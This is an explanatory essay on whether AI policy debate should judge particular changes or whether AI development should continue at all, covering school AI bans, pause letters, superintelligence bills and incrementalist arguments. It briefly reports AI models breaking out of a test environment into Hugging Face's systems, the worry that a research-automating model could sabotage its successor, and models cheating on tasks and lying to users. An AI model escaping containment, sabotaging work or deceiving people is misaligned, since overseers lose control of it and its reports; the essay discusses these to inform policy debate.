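# Should the AI debate be about particular changes or about whether change should happen at all?

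## What does it mean to debate particular changes instead of change itself?

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often disagree about whether to debate particular changes or AI development in general. Some prefer case-by-case evaluation, which means judging each proposed change by its own expected benefits and harms. They might debate whether a company should release a certain model, whether a school should buy a certain tutoring program, or whether a legislature should pass a certain rule. Others take a blanket position on AI development as a whole and want the world to stop it, slow it or speed it up. The strictest blanket position is a general halt, which would stop all development of advanced AI for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold.

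Blanket positions can favour speed too. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China. Trump uses the word as a name for all AI, but in most of this debate it means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Before looking at any particular model, people who accept Trump's premise have a reason to hurry, and people who expect superintelligence to end in disaster have a reason to stop.

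### Changes to systems and changes in society

Developers change AI systems when they train a new model, update an old one or widen a system's permissions, for example by letting it run code without asking. Society changes when schools, employers or hospitals start using these systems. Either kind of change can happen without the other. For example, a school district might approve a tutoring program in August, and the vendor might replace the model inside it in October. The pupils would then have a different tutor, although the district had made no new decision. Or the model might stay the same while a million people start asking it for medical advice, a use its developer never tested. An approval covers only what the reviewer looked at, but people can easily treat it as covering something else.

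A reviewer also needs a baseline to compare the change with. An AI tutor may look poor compared with a good human tutor but fairly good compared with the chatbot a pupil already uses to write essays at home. Two people who seem to disagree about the tutor may only be using different baselines.

### One change, a class of changes, the whole course

The same worry can raise a question about one change, a class of changes or the whole course of AI development. An answer for a class is a class rule, which covers every system or use in a defined group without a separate review of each.

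The first example is the AI tutor. Los Angeles, the second-largest school district in the United States, launched its own AI learning platform, Ed, in March 2024, and the platform later failed (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Debating that particular change meant asking whether pupils would learn more with Ed than without it, what would happen to their data, and whether the district could keep the platform running.

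In September 2026 the Los Angeles school district installed software on student laptops and tablets that blocks every generative AI tool (any program that produces text, images and the like on request). The move surprised parents and the school board, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). The restriction runs for the 2026–27 school year while the district writes new guidelines, according to *Los Angeles school district restricts generative AI access for all students* (Sunil, 2026). The district could apply it without evaluating any individual AI tutor, but it blocked good tutors along with bad ones. New York barred AI tools in elementary and middle schools but left room for tightly controlled pilots in high schools, so a blanket rule covers younger pupils while high schools can use something like case-by-case evaluation.

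Classroom rules on AI need not be permanent. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that both districts had blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and that officials in both were changing their minds by the following summer.

A broader question is whether companies should keep building more capable AI at all, for children or anyone else. A school board may have a view on that but cannot act on it. Even its control over its own pupils is limited, since they can open the same chatbots on their own devices, as Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*.

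Suppose a laboratory has just finished a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its staff propose to let the model write training code, run experiments and help design its successor. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems doing the work of building more capable AI systems. Parts of this work are already routine. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase.

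Debating the proposal as a single change means asking whether this model, with these permissions, might slip errors or sabotage into its successor, whether the staff would notice, and how much time the model saves. Debating it as one of a class of changes means asking what rules should apply to every laboratory that automates its research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers an answer to that second question in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every frontier company, and common limits on how fast unchecked progress may go. The broadest question is whether anyone should keep building these systems when each one brings the next closer.

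If a district turns down a tutor, the rest of AI development goes on much as before. But if a laboratory hands research to its model, later proposals arrive sooner, so whoever approved that change has also partly decided the general course of AI development. The right baseline is unclear here too. Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Compared with a world in which rivals automate anyway, refusing seems to put the laboratory at a disadvantage for almost no benefit, but compared with one in which no laboratory automates, it looks like keeping an agreement.

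Critics of reviewing changes singly rely on a few more terms. An interaction effect is the part of the result of several changes that none of them produces alone. Suppose an AI tutor by itself lowers test scores by 1 point, because it sometimes explains things wrongly, and a cut in teachers' hours by itself lowers them by 2. If both together lower scores by 10, because nobody is left to catch the tutor's mistakes, the interaction effect is 7 points. Cumulative risk is the total chance or amount of harm from many changes, each of which adds a little. Systemic risk takes in both: it arises from how parts combine or from their sum, and not from any one part. (The European Union's AI Act gives the phrase a narrower legal sense.)

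### The calls to pause, ban or slow AI, 2023–2026

Public campaigns since 2023 have mostly sounded like blanket positions. Their texts are narrower.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. A week later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) added that products already on the market could stay there, that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors", and that a threshold of computing power could determine which training runs it covered. The proposal was a temporary rule for one class of systems, and the laboratories did not adopt it.

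The Future of Life Institute also released a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". The prohibition would have no set end date and would not cover AI that falls short of superintelligence.

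On 25 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for an immediate federal moratorium on AI data centres, which house the computers that developers use to train and run models. The moratorium would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share the gains and that AI does not raise electricity prices, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. It covers new construction and the expansion of existing sites, as the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) explains. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) gave the bill little chance in either chamber. The bill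 formally restricts one class of activity, construction, but its sponsors said openly that they wanted to slow AI development as a whole. That makes it the closest to a general brake among these proposals up to that summer.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz considered this the letter's cleverest feature, because people could sign without agreeing on whether the time to intervene had come.

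By September many of the same people thought it had. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's site (2026), lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe". Amodei's essay followed, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow. Both Amodei and Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping. Then on 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the most advanced systems while a new federal department writes safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

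Almost nobody in this sequence asked for a stop to all AI. The campaigners asked for a rule about the most capable systems, or about the machines that train them. An opponent can fairly answer that work at the frontier determines the future course of AI, so a rule about the frontier comes close to a rule about all of it. How close depends on where the rule sets its threshold and how soon ordinary systems reach it.

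### Agenda, rule and burden of proof

"Judge particular changes, not change itself" combines three separate claims. The first is about what people should spend their time discussing. The second is about whether officials or companies should decide on changes one at a time, by class, or for AI as a whole. The third is about the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and who loses if there isn't enough of it.

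A person can hold any of these without the others. Someone may enjoy a public argument about whether humanity should build superintelligence and still want regulators to rule only on individual models. Someone else may find that argument pointless but prefer a rule for a whole class of models, because individual reviews take too long. The 2023 letter contains both a decision rule (no training above GPT-4 for six months) and a burden of proof (developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive"). A reviewer could apply that burden of proof to one system at a time, without a pause.

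Readers of the Statement on Superintelligence have interpreted it as making different kinds of claim. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed it, said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Mowshowitz, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, took it to rule out any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence, and expected that a reasonable version would barely affect other AI development. The Asia Times reading makes the statement a decision about a whole line of development, Russell's makes it a burden of proof, and Mowshowitz's makes it a test for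 single acts. Russell's reading fits the condition about scientific consensus well, but it leaves out the condition about public buy-in. No safety measure can satisfy that condition, which only makes sense if the public is entitled to refuse a technology that works as intended.

### Two ways of going case by case

People who agree to decide each change separately may still want opposite regimes. In one, a developer may go ahead unless somebody shows a specific harm. The heads of Meta and Nvidia came close to this position in September 2026. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg said each company should ensure its own technology is safe and already faced "significant liability" if it failed, while Jensen Huang said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. The other regime is prior approval, in which nobody may make the change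 until a reviewer allows it. Sanders and Casar want this for the advanced systems that their ban would leave legal. Companies would have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment.

It matters which step needs approval. According to Nolan, one of the OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. A reviewer who sees only public releases would not have seen it. That reviewer would also miss the new model in the example above, because the laboratory puts it to work on the next model without having released anything.

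The choice of regime affects only the changes that the evidence does not show to be either safe or harmful. Suppose reviewers can show that 60 of 100 proposed changes are safe and 10 are harmful, leaving 30 unsettled. If changes go ahead unless somebody shows harm, 90 go ahead. Under prior approval, only the 60 shown to be safe do.

Now suppose that models change faster than anyone can test them, so of 100 changes, reviewers can show that 15 are safe and 5 are harmful but cannot tell about the other 80. The permissive regime lets 95 through, and prior approval lets 15 through. Both still evaluate changes case by case, but prior approval is now close to a halt, and the permissive regime is close to no review.

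## Why judge each change on its merits?

Both the permissive regime and prior approval assume that people can usefully examine one change at a time. The arguments for this assumption come from different fields and sometimes lead to different policies, so a person may accept some and reject others.

### "AI" covers many unlike things

Programs that people call AI forecast the weather, mark essays, steer cars and write other programs. A school board deciding whether to buy an essay marker learns very little from a verdict on all of them together. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object even to much narrower categories. A regulator may label a whole field such as insurance "high-risk", but one program in an insurance company may decide who gets paid while another only turns scanned forms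 into text. Risk may differ far more between those two programs than between insurance and other fields. So the argument also counts against careless rules for whole classes of programs.

Judging all uses of AI together can mean losing the good ones along with the harmful ones. Suppose a country has ten uses of AI. Nine do 10 units of good each, and the tenth does 200 units of harm. The total is −110, so if the country had to accept all or none, it should accept none. If it can refuse only the tenth, it keeps 90 units of good. To find that tenth use, someone has to ask the kind of questions Arkoudas asks about proposed regulation in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*: what harm the regulation would prevent, in what context, at what cost, and with what unintended consequences.

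Ezra Klein took the opposite approach in an October 2026 New York Times column. According to Fondacaro (2026), in *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Klein imagined a button that would bring cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery, but would also let machines advance so far that people barely understood the world they lived in. Fondacaro replies that the outcome depends on the institutions and markets that AI enters. A simpler problem is that nobody can press the button for the cures and decline the rest, so the thought experiment rules out case-by-case evaluation without an argument against it. Klein does have a reason for treating the changes as a package, though. He fears that people will hand over their lives through many decisions that each look rational, and finding each decision sound would not address that fear.

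The ten uses are also harder to separate than the arithmetic implies. The same general-purpose model can explain fractions and write a fraudulent email, so preventing the fraud may mean changing or withholding the model that teaches fractions. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that people should separate the uses further downstream, where email filters can catch fraud and sellers of dangerous biological materials can screen orders.

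Judging each change on its merits works when a harm has to get past a checkpoint and the checkpoint holds. OpenAI's test environment did not hold in the Hugging Face break-in, and at least one of the models involved was not in public use, so there was no such use for anyone to refuse.

### "Whether" depends on "how"

An AI system can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on how its developers build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says people can change the odds of disaster. He thinks the odds depend on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Years ago, he writes, some people imagined that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If that were so, one would compare the benefits with the odds and say yes or no.

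Suppose, using invented numbers, that careless development carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and careful development a 0.1% chance. Nobody can then say whether AI is worth the risk without specifying which kind of development they mean. Unger and Narayanan (2026) make a similar point about jobs in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*. They describe AI as a technology, or a class of technologies, that can develop in different directions, such as automating as much human work as possible or helping people and teams do more. Asking whether AI is good for workers overlooks the choice between these directions.

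But developers can build AI carefully only if a careful method exists and they will use it. If every known method carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, they shouldn't build it yet, so asking how to build AI can also settle whether to build it. Amodei accepts this, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So he and the people who want a halt disagree mostly about the factual question of whether good enough methods exist or will exist in time. As the head of an AI company, Amodei has a large stake in the answer being yes.

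A careful company also controls only its own methods. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this method works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

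By November 2026 Amodei wanted more than imitation, and the essay proposes legislation with risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a controlled pace for the frontier. By the end of the essay, an argument about how to build one system has become an argument for rules that cover every frontier laboratory. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But the "how" argument is compatible with a pause, because if developers need two more years to learn to see what a model is doing, waiting is one way to build it carefully.

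### Small steps leave room to correct mistakes

Karl Popper made the classic case for small steps in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted the utopian engineer, who starts from a plan for a whole society, with the piecemeal engineer, who reforms one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. He preferred piecemeal reform largely because people know too little to foresee all the effects of any reform. After changing one thing, reformers can compare the result with what they expected, find the mistake and correct it without much difficulty, but they cannot tell which part went wrong if they changed everything at once.

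Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, argued in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959) that officials make policy in small steps and are right to. Under the textbook method, an official ranks every value at stake, lists every possible policy, traces all the consequences and chooses the best policy. No official has the time or knowledge to do this for a complicated problem. In practice, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and knowingly leave out many consequences. Lindblom thought this tolerable because officials expect to return to the problem, and because groups that suffer from the neglected consequences will complain.

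Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow this pattern. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine someone asking a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or steal. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. The essay also gives real examples. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on the road can do serious harm, so engineers could not let the cars learn by trial and error. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, authorities added circuit breakers that halt trading.

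This sort of learning depends on somebody noticing the mistake and tracing it to its cause. The same essay points out that this is fairly easy with a car and extremely hard with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the products do. AI has uses of both kinds. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mention AI companions and the delusions that some people call "AI psychosis" as social effects that surprised most observers. They conclude that institutions should prepare to react quickly because they cannot predict such effects. That seems right, but it weakens the case for reviewing each product in advance, because the reviewers would have been as surprised as everyone else.

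Yehezkel Dror, another policy scholar, argued against Lindblom in 1964 that muddling through works only when present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much from one round to the next. If a school's AI tutor changes every few months, last year's results may be a poor guide to this year's product. Lindblom later defended small steps by noting that a fast series of them can transform a society sooner than a rare large reform. This is a good answer to people who call small steps timid, but such rapid change is much of what worries people about AI.

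*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that they look at the most careful adopters of AI when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Hospitals may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. But in one study the group cites, 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without any institution having decided that they should. The group expects adoption within AI laboratories to be faster still. It agrees that automated AI research will increase gradually, but argues that gradual change can still be dangerous, just as Mount Everest is dangerous to ski down even though each point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the next.

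The small-step argument needs a claim about pace, and *AI as Normal Technology* supplies one. It calls AI "normal" in the sense that people and institutions decide what a technology does to society, usually over decades. Electricity and the internet also count as normal, so the word does not mean trivial. Inventors find a new method, companies turn it into products, and then workers and organisations have to change their habits. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factories had to change their layout to benefit from it. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy a system, so policymakers can concentrate on deployment and worry less about how fast the technology improves. They thought this would remain true even if AI systems began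 to improve themselves.

Narayanan (2026) has since qualified the framework, arguing in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that people can keep control of AI research while enough points remain at which they check the work, but that this balance could break if AI systems ran the entire loop of building their successors. He called this closed loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than thresholds of computing power.

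This changes where the checking should happen, since a laboratory could close the loop without releasing anything. Narayanan still doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks are in the world the systems have to act on. But for this one process he now looks at development as well as use, and a rule against closing the loop would be a class rule.

### Dynamism, stasis and approval boards

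In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel defends change on broader grounds, dividing people by their attitude to an open future. Dynamists welcome constant creation, discovery and competition, with results nobody knows beforehand. Supporters of stasis want stability and control, and are found on both the left and the right. In the 1990s, for example, some of them opposed free trade for the sake of national sovereignty and others for the sake of social justice.

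In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025), a former member of OpenAI's board, applies the contrast to AI. She argues that the better criticism of AI safety advocates is that some of their policies aim at stasis, not that they are enemies of technology, since many of them love technology and take large risks. Her examples include the assumption that fewer leading AI projects would be safer, and the push in 2023 to license the training of frontier models. The most extreme example comes from a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers the possibility that some invention could destroy civilisation by default and concludes that a general defence against such inventions would need worldwide surveillance in real time.

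Postrel's argument supports judging changes one by one only under the permissive regime. In Postrel's account, stasis also "asks people with new ideas to justify them to boards and commissions". That includes a board that considers each model carefully and with an open mind. Dynamist rules, as Postrel describes them, let people act on their own knowledge and combine simple things in new ways, and they protect competition and criticism. Many people can then test an idea by trying it, and others can copy or abandon it, whereas under prior approval a few people judge it by reading about it.

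Kapoor and Narayanan also want a high bar for restrictions, but they specify more exactly which ones should face it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they name three warning signs: a measure may restrict people before any harm has appeared, burden people who would not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger its justification should be. One precedent they cite is the US government's restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent is a fair warning, but a single case in which the feared technology turned out well cannot show how often that happens.

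Toner does not think criticising stasis settles the matter. A world where humans were dead or powerless would not be dynamic in any sense worth wanting, even if AI systems went on inventing and trading. Neither would a world where a few people used AI to take power and keep it. Toner favours measures that suit a dynamic society, such as transparency, whistleblower protection, outside audits and considerable open access to models, but would still keep some precautionary friction on the open release of frontier models. For that one class of change, Toner accepts a little of what Postrel dislikes.

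Technologies that transform the conditions under which people live and trade are also a problem for dynamism. More houses, ports and power lines change a society in ways people understand, so they can predict the effects and adjust. A powerful new general technology can change what everyone else's plans and promises are worth. Postrel wants people to make enforceable commitments and build their own more detailed rules inside a general framework, and they need time and a fairly predictable world to do that. Someone can therefore want faster housing permits and still want a deliberate public decision before anyone builds AI smarter than humans.

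The distinction is clear enough at the extremes, but it is less helpful for judging the next model from a company that has already released twenty. That model may be a better version of a familiar product, or it may be the first that can run a laboratory's research without people. Somebody has to examine it to find out which.

### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing about AI

Lindblom noticed that legislators often agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Liberals in Congress supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programs, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions. If each side had insisted on settling the role of government first, old people would have waited a long time for their benefits.

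People who argue about AI disagree at least as deeply. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that people who expect superintelligence and people who expect a normal technology will not persuade each other, and that a compromise halfway between their views probably won't work. It instead proposes looking for measures that help on either view, such as early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and compulsory reports of serious incidents, which someone who expects a catastrophe and someone who expects a lot of ordinary fraud can both support.

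However, measures that everyone agrees on may leave the main dispute unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some policies help if one view is right and do damage if the other is. Openly releasing powerful models spreads the means of defence and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but if superintelligence is coming, it also spreads something that nobody can take back. Limiting powerful models to a few closely watched companies has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Legislators cannot choose between these policies by looking for common ground, and if they do nothing, they in effect let companies decide.

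Agreement has not led to much action either. A year after the first essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute authors admitted that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, which both camps support. They blamed slow government with too many points at which someone can block a decision. This weakens the claim that debating particular measures is practical while debating AI as a whole achieves nothing. Amodei reports that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. These steps are voluntary, and they came after a summer of public argument about the pace of AI as a whole, which may have helped to produce them.

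Opinion polls suggest that ordinary Americans can easily answer questions about both particular uses of AI and its growing use in general. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Of these, 74% said that AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66% said the same of developing new medicines. But 73% said that it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Half said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% said that they were more excited than concerned.

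Polls on the general course of AI find strong support for restraint. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. They chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation.

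The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to accept when the question includes no possible downside of waiting. The Gallup question did include one, although it was vague. The 64% also combines people who want proof first, which is a view about the burden of proof, with people who say "never", which is a view about whether superintelligence should be developed at all.

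The Pew answers fit the argument that AI covers many different things, because the same people wanted it for medicines but not for faith. The other two polls fit less well with the idea that people cannot agree about AI as a whole, because large majorities of the public seem to agree that its development needs more care. The deep disagreement is mostly among experts, companies and politicians, who would have to write the rules.

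### Is opposition to change just a preference for the familiar?

People tend to prefer whatever they already have. The economist Jack Knetsch (1989) gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had. They had received the gifts by chance, so differences in taste cannot explain why so many declined. Psychologists and economists call this sort of preference status quo bias.

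Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). When someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, the test is to consider whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would also be bad, they are claiming that the present amount is about the best possible, and they owe an explanation of why. Without one, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

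Suppose a school gives each pupil one hour of individual help a week from a teacher. The head proposes adding half an hour with an AI tutor, and a parent objects that more individual help would make pupils dependent. If the parent also wouldn't want the teacher's hour cut to 30 minutes, they have to explain why one hour is the right amount, even though the school probably set it to fit budgets and timetables.

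Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test. Suppose a shortage of teachers cuts the hour to 30 minutes, and the parent agrees to 30 minutes with the AI tutor to make up the loss. A year later the teachers return and can give the full hour again. If the parent would rather keep the tutor as well, so that pupils get an hour and a half, the parent has little reason left for opposing an hour and a half in the first place.

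The parent may have good answers. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds, including the burden of making the change and the risk of unknown effects. Perhaps the parent objected only to a private company recording what children say, not to the amount of help. The test works on a quantity that can go up or down, but many arguments about AI concern what kind of thing someone is adding. Under the test, people who oppose a change must give a reason, but this doesn't show that the change is good, and people who propose it should have to give a reason too.

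Past opponents of technology often had reasons of this sort. The New Atlantis' *You Don't Have to Use AI* recalls John Ruskin, the English critic who attacked the railways. Railways did bring substantial losses, and it was not irrational to point them out at the time. The fact that railways later seemed worth having doesn't show that Ruskin was biased. A different error, motivated reasoning, may be more common among today's critics. *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments* holds that writers and artists whose livelihoods AI threatens accept poor arguments against it. The reversal test catches this error only when the person making it can't come up with a plausible reason.

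When the test is applied to AI development as a whole, people who call for a slower pace pass it. They think that faster would be worse and slower would be better, so they are not defending the present pace. People who oppose both slowing down and speeding up have to explain why companies competing for customers have arrived at roughly the right pace.

If the quantity is instead how capable AI systems are, supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence do want to stop at some level, and one can ask them why that level is best. They can answer that people might lose control of AI beyond that level, however capable today's systems are. If true, that would be the kind of reason Bostrom and Ord ask for.

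## Why settle first whether AI development should go on?

People who want to ban superintelligence say that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than humans, and that examining such systems one at a time will not help. If both claims are true, debating the details of each new model uses up the time in which governments could still stop development.

### When no version is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has made this case for longer than almost anyone. In November 2025 members of its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their case starts from how developers make AI. Developers use an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model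 performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from the weights why the model made a choice or what it would do in a situation unlike its training, so nobody can adjust them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have also failed to solve easier problems, since users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues expect the harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

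This is also why they reject licensing as a substitute for a halt. They write that nobody, "including regulators or an international standards body", knows how to make advanced AI share human values. A licensing office would therefore have no sound design to compare an application with. They concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but think superintelligence is an exception.

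Suppose laboratories submit 100 designs for a superintelligence and only 10 are safe. Reviewers pass 9 of the safe designs and mistakenly pass 18 of the 90 unsafe ones, so two-thirds of the designs they approve are unsafe. If 90 of the designs were safe, reviewers with the same error rates would pass 81 safe designs and 2 unsafe ones. A school district could accept that result when buying tutoring programs, but if a single unsafe superintelligence can kill everyone, even 2 unsafe approvals are too many.

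*The problem*, an essay by MIRI researchers, reaches the same conclusion, that humanity should not build superintelligence at least until scientists agree it can do so and survive. One reader objected that this relies on a very fast takeoff, a rapid jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the jump takes years, developers will work with many systems in between and can learn from their failures. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some support for both views. People discovered it and nobody died, so developers can learn from it. But OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and with a more capable system two weeks might be too long.

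A person can support a halt without expecting near-certain disaster. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they consider even that unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. These figures are personal judgements, since there are no past cases to count, and informed people's estimates differ enormously. Even a 10% risk doesn't justify a halt by itself, because the halt also has to reduce the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

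Supporters of a halt want to decide this first because they think the chance to stop will not last. Irving expects the answers to the most important questions to come too late. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act now and not wait for another warning shot (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors will find it harder to check that everyone has stopped as chips spread and AI systems speed up their own development. Governments could therefore lose the option of a halt while they are still reviewing models, without ever having decided against it.

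### What does it cost to stop too soon?

Anyone who stops AI development may be stopping something safe. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher who studies the future of AI, calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. She argues that even a badly designed rule will very often just slow AI more than intended, which is the less serious mistake.

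Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, took the opposite view in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that people will die if AI is slowed, since it could prevent many deaths, from car crashes to pandemics, and he called letting people die this way a form of murder. A regulator who slows AI may be less to blame than a murderer, since the disease kills the patient, but the patient loses just as much.

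A rough calculation can compare the lives lost through delay with those lost through extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously to Andreessen, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive, while extinction would kill everyone. So a year's delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should accept a year's delay that lowers it to 9%. But if the risk is only 0.1%, even a year's delay that removed it entirely would lose more lives than it saved.

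A ten-year halt would have to lower the risk by 7.5 points, so "minuscule" seems too strong for a long halt. But the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If future generations count, extinction is far worse than a delay of even fifty years, as long as the delay ends.

A pause in AI development might not end. LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone dies anyway. Wolajacy attributes AI progress to steadily cheaper computing in the long run and heavy investment in the short run. That investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets, so a pause would probably scare investors away and bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress.

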